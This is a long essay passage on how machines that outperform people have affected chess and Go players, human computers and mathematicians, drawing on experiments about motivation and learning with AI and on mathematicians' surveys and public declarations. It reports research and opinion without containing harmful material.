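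A phone can now beat the world champion, so tournaments need policing. In 2019 the Latvian grandmaster Igors Rausis was caught using one in the toilet during a tournament and lost his title. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen withdrew from an event after losing to Hans Niemann, and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was younger but denied ever doing so at the board, and sued for $100 million. They settled in 2023, and nobody has produced evidence that he cheated in that game. Organisers now search players with metal detectors and delay broadcasts so a helper can't send moves back, while statisticians check whether a player's moves resemble an engine's too closely. These measures are a nuisance, but they mostly work because a game takes a few hours and the players sit in one room.

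### Go

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. The next year it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0. Ke concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Lee handed in his resignation on 19 November 2019, at 36. He had won 18 international and 32 domestic events in a 24-year career, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He explained that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (The Next Web, *World champion Go player retires*, 2019).

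People usually quote this as Lee's reason for stopping, and it sounds like wounded pride, but he has since explained himself differently. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that in 2024 he said he could no longer enjoy playing, and that people's awe of originality had largely disappeared since AI arrived. This year he told MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, "But if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (also quoted in a forum thread, smatovic's *Article*, 2026). A player who cares only about being unbeatable could ignore the machines and try to beat other people. Lee's complaint is harder to escape, because it is about other people copying the machines' moves. In August he described himself as someone who had lost his job to AI and told his audience not to panic, according to the Korean report by 연 (2026), *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람*.

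Nobody had dismissed him, though, and the profession carried on without him. This November Lee Chang-ho, who is 51 and was the dominant player of the previous generation, became the first professional to win 2,000 games. He said that he likes Go and just kept playing (권, 2026, *세계 최초 프로 통산 2000승*). Two of the greatest players in history faced the same machines and drew opposite conclusions, so it would be a mistake to treat either as typical.

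Lee Sedol wrote that Go became even more popular in Korea after his match (Lee, in *8 years later*), though he wrote this for Google's own site. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) offers better evidence. It analyses 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024 and finds that the international community of players is now the largest it has ever been. Its database covers high-level games, so it is a better guide to serious players than to casual ones.

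The machines' lead may not be absolute. In July the top-ranked Shin Jin-seo won a series against the program KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. The significance of his win depends on the match terms, because Go players can even out a match by giving the weaker side extra stones at the start. In 2018 Ke Jie lost to another program even with a two-stone handicap in his favor.

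### Better players or better memories?

If Go players only copy the machine, then Lee is right about the answer key, and the survival of professional Go is less encouraging than it looks. Researchers can test whether they do, because the records of professional games are nearly complete and a strong program can grade every move.

Suppose the program calculates that Black has a 54% chance of winning with the program's top-ranked move and a 51% chance with the move Black actually chose. Black's move is then three percentage points worse. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study that graded more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in this way. The quality of play had changed little for decades before AlphaGo, then rose markedly. Novel moves, meaning those nobody had played before in the same position, became more common and better after AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues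 suggest that people broke with traditional habits and explored more because of the machines.

The new programs were probably responsible for the rise after 2016, though other causes, such as better training in general, are possible. In a natural experiment that Bilalić and colleagues recount, Korean professionals doing military service had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers who had access did.

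Go players' improvement after AlphaGo doesn't show whether they understood the game better. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that the improvement came mostly in the first 50 moves. Players can prepare that part of the game at home, so we would expect memorisation to help there. The improvement was also much larger once people could run the programs themselves and see the lines the programs were analysing, instead of just the moves AlphaGo had played.

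In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied joseki, the standard corner sequences in Go, in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. For 15 years the four most popular sequences made up 8% to 13% of the total, but after strong programs became public their share rose to as much as 37%. The sequence that became the most popular had hardly ever appeared before. Players also spent less time on these openings and more on the later part of the game, where preparation doesn't help. The top tenth of players converged on the same sequences more than the bottom tenth did, perhaps because the programs don't explain their moves and only a very good player can work out why a move is good.

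So players copied a lot in the opening, but the evidence that they also got better at the rest of the game is weaker. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the outcome in each part of the board depends on the others. They added random stones to a position and used KataGo to see which areas changed hands together. By this measure, professionals now play more entangled positions than they did before 2016, closer to those of the engines. Players can't memorise a whole middlegame, so they seem to have learned to do this. But the increase began after 2008, well before AlphaGo, and an entangled position isn't necessarily a well-played one. Human error rates still rise as fights accumulate.

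Shin Jin-seo, the top Go player, matches AI's first choice of move only a little over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Beheim describes the change in opening moves after AlphaGo as brief and modest compared with that of the early twentieth century, when young Japanese professionals overturned centuries of theory. Programs that learned without any human games also rediscovered many of the openings that people already liked, so Ke Jie was probably too harsh on earlier players.

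Go has survived as an activity and a profession, but people have lost much of their role in discovering the best ways to open a game. That was the part of Go most like research, and the part Lee seems to miss.

### Hand calculation

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who did calculations by hand. When the French government wanted new logarithm tables in the 1790s, Gaspard de Prony organised the work like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group broke them down into simple steps, and some 60 to 80 people did the additions and subtractions. The Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government opened in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed, had about 450 computers at its height.

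During the Second World War the US Army employed about 200 women to calculate firing tables for its guns. Each 60-second trajectory took one woman around 20 hours with a desk calculator. ENIAC, an electronic computer the army unveiled in 1946, took 30 seconds. The occupation disappeared within a generation or so, though human computers kept working for some years because electronic ones were rare and people didn't quite trust them. Before his orbital flight in 1962, John Glenn asked for Katherine Johnson of NASA to check the machine's figures by hand.

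The people who paid human computers wanted the tables and didn't care who calculated them. No spectators followed the computers' careers, so once a machine could supply the same numbers for less, there was no reason to keep paying people to do it. Some of the computers found better work, including the six women who became ENIAC's first programmers, but only by moving to a job that machines couldn't yet do.

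People still do arithmetic by hand and in their heads, although it is no longer a profession. Since 2004, a few dozen people at a time have competed in the Mental Calculation World Cup, where they multiply eight-digit numbers and extract square roots in their heads. Schools still want children to be able to multiply, even though nobody needs their answers. Since 2022, children in England have had to take a test of 25 multiplications at the age of eight or nine, with six seconds for each.

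Calculation used to be a large part of what made mathematicians famous. According to Windows on Theory, mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy won jobs through equation-solving duels and kept their formulas secret. When machines took over calculation, the profession came to admire other things. Jordan Ellenberg described this habit in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, quoted in Understanding AI: "once your laptop can do it, it's not mathematics anymore". He compared mathematicians to action heroes outrunning a fireball. Moving on has worked well so far because there was always something harder to do. Under the wide form of the Solved Axiom, machines would be better at whatever mathematicians turned to next.

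### How Thurston emptied a field

A subject can lose its people without competition from machines. In the 1970s the young William Thurston worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. He quickly proved a series of major theorems, including one that says exactly which spaces can have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped coming, and eventually he left as well.

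Thurston insists that the subject had not run out of good questions, and he gives two other explanations. First, his papers assumed background that few readers had, so newcomers found them forbidding. Second, he had supposed that people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand things for themselves and get credit for theorems, and he had left them little chance to do either.

He handled his next subject, three-dimensional spaces, differently. He tried to convey how he thought in notes that he sent to about 1,200 people, who held seminars on them all over the world. Readers complained that a single passage could take them three weeks to work out, but they kept going, and the subject flourished. His results there were even more dramatic than those on foliations, which suggests that brilliance alone doesn't drive people away.

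This is only Thurston's account of events that he caused. *As Thurston Says* criticises educational writers for drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, and his essay is one of its main examples. Still, an exodus is fairly public, and he had no obvious reason to invent one that reflected badly on his own papers.

The episode matters here because foliations unexpectedly survived in some of the four senses but not in others. People still had plenty to contribute, and by Thurston's account the work was still worth doing, but they stopped doing it. Understanding AI points out that AI could drive people away in the same way. It might do so in every field at once, whereas the mathematicians who left foliations could move to a neighboring subject.

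### Is mathematics like a game?

Defenders of mathematics prefer to cite chess and Go because they are the hopeful cases. But human chess survives partly because organisers can keep engines out of tournaments, and nobody can keep AI away from mathematicians racing to prove a theorem. Any of them may be using it, openly or not, and none can be sure about the others. Winning that race then means something quite different, as winning at chess would if every player secretly consulted an engine.

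Supervised contests, like the olympiads for schoolchildren, could preserve competition among mathematicians, but only over problems that somebody can solve in an afternoon. Research takes months and happens largely in people's heads, at home or on walks, so it is much closer to correspondence chess, where a ban on engines could not be enforced. People still play correspondence chess, but few follow the games. If mathematicians gave most credit for understanding, as Gowers proposes, secret use of machines would be less of a threat, because examiners can question people in person.

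Mathematicians also lack spectators. People pay to watch grandmasters who would lose to a phone, but hardly anyone would pay to watch a mathematician think. That is a serious problem for anyone who expects spectators to replace public funding. It matters less for whether mathematics survives as an activity, because almost no chess players have an audience either, and many of them pay to enter tournaments. Explanations of mathematics do have a large audience. The YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, which animates mathematical ideas, has more than six million subscribers. They come for the ideas and for Grant Sanderson's explanations, and few would mind that someone else proved the theorems long ago. This audience could support some good teachers, but not thousands of researchers.

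Playing these games also differs from research because research results accumulate. A theorem stays proved, as djbinder pointed out, and a mathematician who proves it again can't expect a journal to publish her work. Some results in Go's opening theory also accumulate, and people largely handed that work over to machines within a few years.

The cases differ most in what people are paid for. Sponsors and fans pay chess players because the players are human, whereas governments paid human computers for numbers. Mathematicians are paid for a mixture of things. They are in the position of the army's human computers in 1946 insofar as a government wants theorems, but closer to grandmasters insofar as students want a human teacher. Nobody has had to find out how much of their pay is for each, because until now the same person supplied both.

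## Experiments on motivation, learning and the value placed on human work

A lot changed for chess and Go players in the years when machines overtook them, so it is hard to tell how the machines themselves affected the players' motivation. Experimenters can change one thing at a time, for example by showing only some workers a machine doing their job, or by printing the same poem under two different bylines. Nobody seems to have run such experiments on research mathematicians, so the evidence comes from students, programmers and people paid a few dollars to take part in online studies.

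### Watching a machine do your job

The experiment closest to the mathematicians' situation, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), had 296 Americans design small computer games with an AI coding agent. Each started from a plain version of a game like Tetris or Pong, asked the agent for three rounds of changes, and earned whatever another participant was willing to pay to play the result. Another 180 people with creative jobs, such as game developers and graphic designers, did the same. A random two-thirds of the designers also watched an AI redesign a game by itself, and then designed another of their own.

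The AI designed better games than either group of designers. Players were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for its games and 37 cents for the first group's. The AI also beat the professionals, by a smaller margin. Both groups had expected to beat the AI, but they changed their minds as soon as they read its idea for a game.

Watching the AI made people slightly less proud of the games they designed afterwards. Their pride fell by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile, and this result was only just statistically significant. Their enjoyment didn't change significantly, and neither did the amount they would pay to design a game instead of skipping the task. Players rated their later games as more fun and more creative.

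Tsimerman predicted that many people might not want to do mathematics once machines solve the problems. These designers still wanted to design games, but most of them had been doing it for less than an hour, and players still paid them for the results. A mathematician who has worked on one conjecture for twenty years has much more pride to lose.

In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to rate slogans for a public health campaign. They told some participants that a person had written the slogans and others that AI had, though the slogans were identical. Afterwards, as the think tank Brookings explains, participants could choose to propose a slogan of their own. Those who thought AI had written the examples put in about 13% less voluntary effort, although the task felt only slightly less meaningful to them. They may have felt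 redundant, or they may have decided that a campaign using AI-written slogans didn't deserve extra help.

An economic model, *Replaceable but Employed*, separates two things that workers may care about: producing something useful, and the difference that their own performance makes. A machine that could do the job reduces that difference, even if nobody uses it. This would fit the game designers, who lost a little pride but kept their enjoyment, though the model is purely theoretical.

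Students describe something similar. In the interviews for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), nearly all the beginning programmers said AI had affected their motivation, in some cases just because they knew they could use it. Interviews like these can't show how large the effect is.

### Working with AI, then without it

Other researchers let people use AI and then take it away. In the best-known study of this kind, described in Fortune (2025), Wu and colleagues gave 3,500 people short office tasks, such as drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. People who had used ChatGPT reported an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation (roughly, interest in the task itself) and a 20% rise in boredom.

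Few people write performance reviews because they enjoy it, though, and writing an email probably feels duller just after a machine has written one for you. People who enjoy an activity may keep doing it despite this effect, as people who like walking still go for walks even though walking feels slow after a car ride.

Which part of the work the AI takes over seems to matter. beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness* summarises an experiment in which 269 people did writing tasks from their own occupations, either without AI, in collaboration with it, or by copying what it wrote. Copying made the work feel more meaningless. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* adds that writers who are passive in the early creative stage can be less satisfied and produce worse work, and that the strongest writers may lose the most. If mathematicians are similar,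 they would be less happy checking the details for an AI that supplies all the ideas than supplying the ideas themselves and having the AI check the details.

People also report feeling less authentic about creative work they have done with AI than about work they have done alone. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), they felt less intrinsically motivated as well, and more guilty and ashamed. Some of the guilt may come from the belief that using AI is cheating, and that belief could fade.

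*What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which some people could see AI interpretations of the poems they were reading. One of them felt that the AI had been so thorough that "there was not anything else for me to say", which resembles, on a small scale, Hampshire's fear of a library that already contains every book. Others ignored the AI because they wanted to connect with the poems personally.

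AI can also make people more motivated. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, cites several studies in which it did. In one eight-week study, Chinese language learners felt more in control and less anxious when they used Duolingo and similar tools. Beginners who are stuck on grammar may be glad of the help. They have no expert reputation that AI could threaten, so their experience is a poor guide to how experts will feel.

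### Practising with AI

Most of the pleasures that mathematicians describe are available only to people who can do some mathematics, which they learn by practising. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how AI affects that practice, run in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost. Some practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI.

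The chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same. The tutor therefore avoided most of the harm, but its gains in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

Withholding answers may not fully explain the difference, because the researchers had also given the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes. The chatbot had to solve the problems itself, and the GPT-4 model behind it often got them wrong.

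In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online trials with adults. Participants solved fraction problems like (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 in two trials and answered reading questions in the third. Some had an AI in a sidebar, which the researchers supplied with the solutions to avoid wrong answers. The researchers removed the AI without warning before the last three questions.

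In the first fractions trial, the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass that filter by asking the AI. In the second, they screened everyone beforehand. Of the 585 people who remained, those who had lost the AI solved 71% of the last questions and the others solved 77%. In the reading trial the figures were 76% and 89%.

People who had lost the AI also skipped more questions (8% against 1% in the reading trial), which the researchers interpret as lower persistence. In the second fractions trial the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance. There was also no penalty for skipping, so some people may simply have been annoyed at losing the AI. Because the test came immediately afterwards, it is unknown whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

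Most of the AI users in the second trial said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the last questions. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. The two groups of AI users had done about equally well on the pretest, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways.

Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. On a quiz afterwards, the half who had worked with an AI assistant averaged 50% and the other half 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix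 them. In the AI group, the seven people who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% and the four who had the AI write all their code averaged 39%, but these subgroups are too small to prove much.

In the first of the pilot studies for this experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. They were being paid, so like MacIntyre's chess-playing child they had every reason to cheat. Someone who does mathematics for pleasure has less reason to, but she too will be able to get the answer from AI whenever she gets stuck.

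### When AI helps people learn

One of the better trials, however, found that access to AI improved learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a five-question test taken without it, a gain of about a third of a question. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. They also enjoyed the work 13% more. Some of them broke the rules during the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

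This result may differ from the others because of the subjects being taught. You can learn what carbon capture is from a good explanation, but you learn to solve equations or fix programs mainly by doing it. Mathematics requires both kinds of learning, so even the guides in Litt's library would have to set exercises.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such trials, suggests that the outcome depends on who does the thinking, though no trial has yet established this. When 968 people practised empathetic communication and the AI only judged and coached them, they improved by almost one standard deviation. But an AI can also give too little help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who received only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than those the AI told what to change.

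A good AI tutor can also help by choosing the right exercise. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students whose AI tutor ordered practice problems to suit them scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than a comparison group. If tutors like this keep improving, students who want to learn mathematics will need human teachers less, whether or not they enjoy their company.

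AI feedback may harm talented students more than others. In a physics trial reported in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), an AI lowered the top third's scores for self-regulated learning (the ability to plan and monitor their own study) by about half a standard deviation when it recommended hints, and by almost a full standard deviation when it recommended answers and explanations. However, the top third was only 41 students, and the other students showed no significant change.

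Few studies last long enough to show how AI affects an education. Fan mentions one in which students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The trade publication PPC Land reports on a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. With AI use, their homework scores rose by 18% and their exam scores fell by 20%. The researchers attribute both changes to the same behaviour, but because they tracked the pupils' own use of AI, the cause is less certain than it would be in a randomised trial.

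### What a human byline is worth

Kontorovich's prediction that mathematicians will keep their jobs requires people to value human teachers enough to pay for them. The game experiment tested a simple version of this by telling some players who had designed each game. Players who weren't told were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for human-designed ones, and players who were told were willing to pay 6.0 cents more. The gap between the two groups was well within chance. The players who were told had noticed the labels, since they later recalled them correctly for 93% of games. Telling them that the human designer would receive the money made no difference.

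This suggests that a "made by humans" label would do little to help sell theorems. Teaching may be different, because students get to know their teachers, whereas the players never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that familiarity between makers and buyers might raise the value of human work even if a label doesn't. They also question how far their results extend to books, music or scientific research.

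The results for literature are mixed. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose which of two passages better matched a given style. Without labels, they slightly preferred the AI's passages, choosing them 55% of the time. Labels shifted their choices by about 14 percentage points towards whichever passage they believed a person had written, and neutral wording such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar shift. AI models given the same task were more biased in favour of human authors, with a shift of 34 points.

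*Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered experiment with roughly 250 readers of short fiction, found no reliable effect of author labels on story scores. Stories scored 4.72 on average with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none. A study of that size could have missed a modest preference for human authors, but probably not a strong one.

People also seem to assume that work they love was made by a human. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) bases this claim partly on an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT, and guessed after each one whether a person had written it. If readers admire a poem partly because they imagine a person behind it, a label saying that AI wrote it might spoil it for them.

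Older experiments suggest why authorship matters. In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues found that people rated a poem more highly if they thought it had taken the poet 18 hours instead of four. George Newman and Paul Bloom reported in 2012 that people value a duplicate painting less if its artist copied the original than if both artists happened to paint the same scene. So people respond to what the artist did as well as to the object. That is encouraging for a mathematician who proves a known theorem without looking at the machine's proof, since she hasn't copied anything. But the participants were judging art, often hypothetical, and didn't have to pay for it.

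### Proofs and research

Hardly any of these experiments use mathematics that would interest a mathematician. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs of results in Euclid's *Elements* and finds that they draw on earlier results in systematically different ways. It also cites mathematicians who complain that AI proofs dwell on trivial details and seem "not written for humans". These mathematicians knew that the proofs came from a machine, so it is hard to tell how much of their complaint is about the writing.

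The nearest thing to a test on research is *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), in which four human reviewers judged research proposals without being told who had written them. They correctly identified 79% of the AI's proposals and 72% of the human ones, whereas players of the computer games couldn't tell the difference. Hiding the author's name therefore isn't enough to get an unbiased judgment from experts, because they will often guess correctly whether an AI wrote the work.

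A better experiment would give a group of mathematicians the same explanation of a theorem, telling half of them that a colleague wrote it and the other half that an AI did. Researchers could then measure how long each half spends reading the explanation, how well they understand it, and whether they would use it in a course. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, although a few hundred mathematicians could complete it in an afternoon.

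### The premises

No experiment can test whether effort is pointless when no result depends on it, because that is a claim about value. People who make this claim often also predict that others will lose the will to work. The game designers' results are weak evidence against that prediction, and the slogan writers' results are weak evidence for it. Unlike most mathematicians, neither group had chosen the activity for its own sake.

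The games give a little support to the premise that AI will do all intellectual work better, because AI beat professionals at deciding what other people would enjoy, a matter of taste, which many people expect to remain a human strength. But designing a one-minute game is a much smaller achievement than inventing Galois theory, and Klainerman could accept the result without changing his mind.

Defenders of human mathematics have better evidence for the premise that people must do some of the work themselves to understand it. The results for the Turkish pupils and the programmers roughly fit that premise. But the same trials suggest that many people will let the machine do the work when they can, which makes them less likely to understand it.

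In the model of knowledge collapse by Acemoglu and colleagues, people put in less effort when AI gives them good answers. The trials support this assumption, but none measures whether effort falls steeply enough for knowledge to collapse completely.

Kontorovich's Learning Axiom remains untested. A test would compare, over a whole course, a human teacher with an AI that explains at least as well, and have students pay for whichever they prefer. The trials of AI tutors mostly measure exam scores, and the experiments with labels mostly concern art and entertainment.

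All of the adults in these studies, and nearly all of the students, learned to read and count before machines could write an essay. They may miss being needed because they remember it. It will take at least another decade to find out how children who have never been better than a machine at intellectual work respond. They might not mind being outperformed, as young chess players don't seem to, or they might see no reason to start learning.

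## What mathematicians say and what their institutions are doing

Nobody has run those experiments on mathematicians, but mathematicians have talked a great deal this year about what AI is doing to them. Their testimony probably overrepresents people with strong feelings, who are more likely to write blog posts or speak to reporters. Almost everyone also has a personal stake. Professors have jobs to defend, students have to decide whether to make a career of mathematics, and people at AI companies benefit if the public believes in their models. What mathematicians and universities do is better evidence, but there is little of it yet because most departments admit doctoral students and hire only once a year.

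### The congress in Philadelphia

A reporter from Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors. Their answers fell roughly into three groups, though the article doesn't say how many gave each answer. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least for now, and expected AI to help them. Some thought AI might eventually do all of mathematics better than people, but bristled at the idea that mathematics would then be "solved". Others, such as Tsimerman, doubted that the profession would survive in its present form.

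Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, was one of the optimists. He expects mathematicians to come up with theories and ideas while AI handles some of the technical details. As AI gets stronger, he says, mathematicians will redefine what counts as a technical detail, and "the joy we get from studying math will not change". His forecast about work is wrong if the wide form of the Solved Axiom holds, but his claim about joy could still be true, though a new Fields medallist has less reason than most mathematicians to worry about losing that joy.

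Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, already enjoys his work more with AI. He used to face a 500-page textbook that might be irrelevant when he wanted a tool from an unfamiliar area. Now AI points him to the results he needs, and he feels more motivated to read them. He pays $200 a month for this, and wants the AI to work on his ideas instead of replacing them.

Jeremy Avigad told the reporter that people early in their careers are generally more anxious because they are less established. AI can increasingly solve the manageable problems they learn on, and funders who think it can replace mathematicians may cut the posts they hope to get. Students also have to choose a career now and can't wait to see what happens, as a tenured professor can.

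All these interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes solution, and some people have since changed their minds. Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI earlier this year. In September he wrote with mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement" and said the situation had become markedly worse, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

### Asking the people with most to lose

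Nobody seems to have surveyed a random sample of mathematicians. The most informative survey so far is *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT. Between 17 September and 8 October, they collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the US. They asked colleagues elsewhere to forward the form to their departments, and it also spread through group chats. They call the survey an informal temperature check, and its response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the form.

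In a survey, 69.9% of the 266 people who answered the question said their probability of staying in academic mathematics had gone down over the last couple of months. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reported this in its headline as 70% of graduate students thinking of quitting. This overstates the result, because a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% gave the same answer as one who had started applying for jobs at banks. However, almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, so the figure might well be higher today.

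According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% of respondents expect more difficulty in getting an academic post. DeepTech reports that over half of those who use AI in their research don't enjoy it, yet about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the top subscription. One respondent said they would prefer never to use AI in mathematics but don't want to fall behind others who use it to work faster. They would strictly follow a rule limiting its use if the field agreed on one. Many of their colleagues might also be happier under such a rule, but it would be about as hard to enforce as a ban on engines in correspondence chess.

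Other questionnaires have different weaknesses. Hagen (2026) says his *Informal questionnaire for researchers* "definitely won't be" rigorous. TheHigherGeometer (2026) describes a November poll open only to people who have published in a mathematics journal in the last five years, which excludes many students. After each answer, the poll shows participants how others have voted.

### The Leiden Declaration

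Many more mathematicians have signed public statements. In September 2025 about 60 people from 10 countries met in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics, and 16 of them spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). They published it on 2 June. The authors list five values of mathematical research and five ways in which AI threatens them:

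- Proofs give certainty and show why something is true. AI can produce plausible arguments that are wrong and hard to tell from correct ones.
- Particular people take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. Models often reuse human work without citing it.
- Anyone should be able to check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. If the profession starts rewarding the use of AI for its own sake, people who lack access to it or refuse to use it lose out.
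- Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth and difficulty. Companies announce results in press releases before anyone can apply those standards.
- Mathematicians decide for themselves what is worth studying. Money from technology companies may pull them towards whatever is easiest to automate.

The authors ask mathematicians to disclose which tools they use and to reserve authorship for humans. They want mathematical societies to support laboratories independent of industry, and governments to regulate AI companies and pay for public computing. They ask companies that work with mathematicians to follow the profession's standards and to let employees speak openly about company policy.

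The declaration had just over 130 signatures when it came out, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. Harris, who helped write it, reported more than 2,100 by 11 June (*Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, 2026), and the declaration's own list of *Signatories* later reached 4,487. Some signatories are students or work in neighbouring fields such as physics.

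The International Mathematical Union also endorsed the declaration, though its secretary general said he didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. Supporters of the declaration disagree about AI itself. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, sees "fantastic possibilities" in AI as a research assistant if it is used honestly, but calls most of what is going on "a total mess" (IMA, *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*). Other mathematicians want their colleagues to avoid AI and AI companies altogether, which the declaration doesn't ask them to do.

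### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. 第一财经 (2026), *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, reports that they had discussed it for only a week because they thought the matter was urgent. Their main argument, close to the one Tao made in July, is that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding and AI companies have made it the target. The medallists fear that mass-producing answers will destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They also accuse companies of announcing results too hastily to cite earlier work properly, and point out that supervisors set problems largely so that students learn by solving them.

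More than 7,200 people signed in the first five days, up to 16 September. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) reports a total of just over 8,000 by 13 November. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, published a post explaining why he hadn't signed.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he finds it strange that mathematicians spent decades building institutions that reward output and now blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to change how the profession hires and promotes people. His complaint is fair, because departments control their own hiring and can do little about OpenAI's goals.

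Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He says that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that nobody mourns the skill of finding longitude now that we have GPS. The comparison fits sailors, who wanted to know where they were, better than it fits someone who wanted to understand the sky.

A third letter had a wider subject. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president to declare an AI emergency, citing the pace of development and what it means for humanity, and another 500 mathematicians endorsed the letter. The society held a conference in October, which about 300 people attended in London and 700 online, as Luckhurst (2026) describes in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*

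### Loss and gain

Aaronson wrote after the Navier–Stokes announcement that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems. Two days after the announcement, the number theorist Ken Ono, who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, spoke to some 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley. According to Quanta Magazine, he told them that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed and that they needed to brace themselves. The audience was angry and kept interrupting him with questions before he could finish a slide. Ono may be right, but he made the prediction while working for an AI company.

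Brandenberger and colleagues collected accounts of smaller, more specific losses. They printed a random half of the written answers they had permission to quote, so the selection at least doesn't favour the most dramatic ones.

One respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter proof. They have stopped doing such proofs themselves. Another has written papers around proofs that AI discovered and considers them good for a CV, but isn't proud of them. A third has seen collaborators' papers "killed" when AI companies announced results on the same questions, one of them in percolation theory. This respondent doesn't use AI and is now afraid to discuss unfinished work, which they used to love.

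This fear doesn't seem unreasonable. A student visiting another respondent's lab heard about a problem the group had agreed to work on without much AI, and afterwards privately sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof. If people stop talking about unfinished work, they lose the company that Thurston thought most mathematicians need, even while their jobs are still safe.

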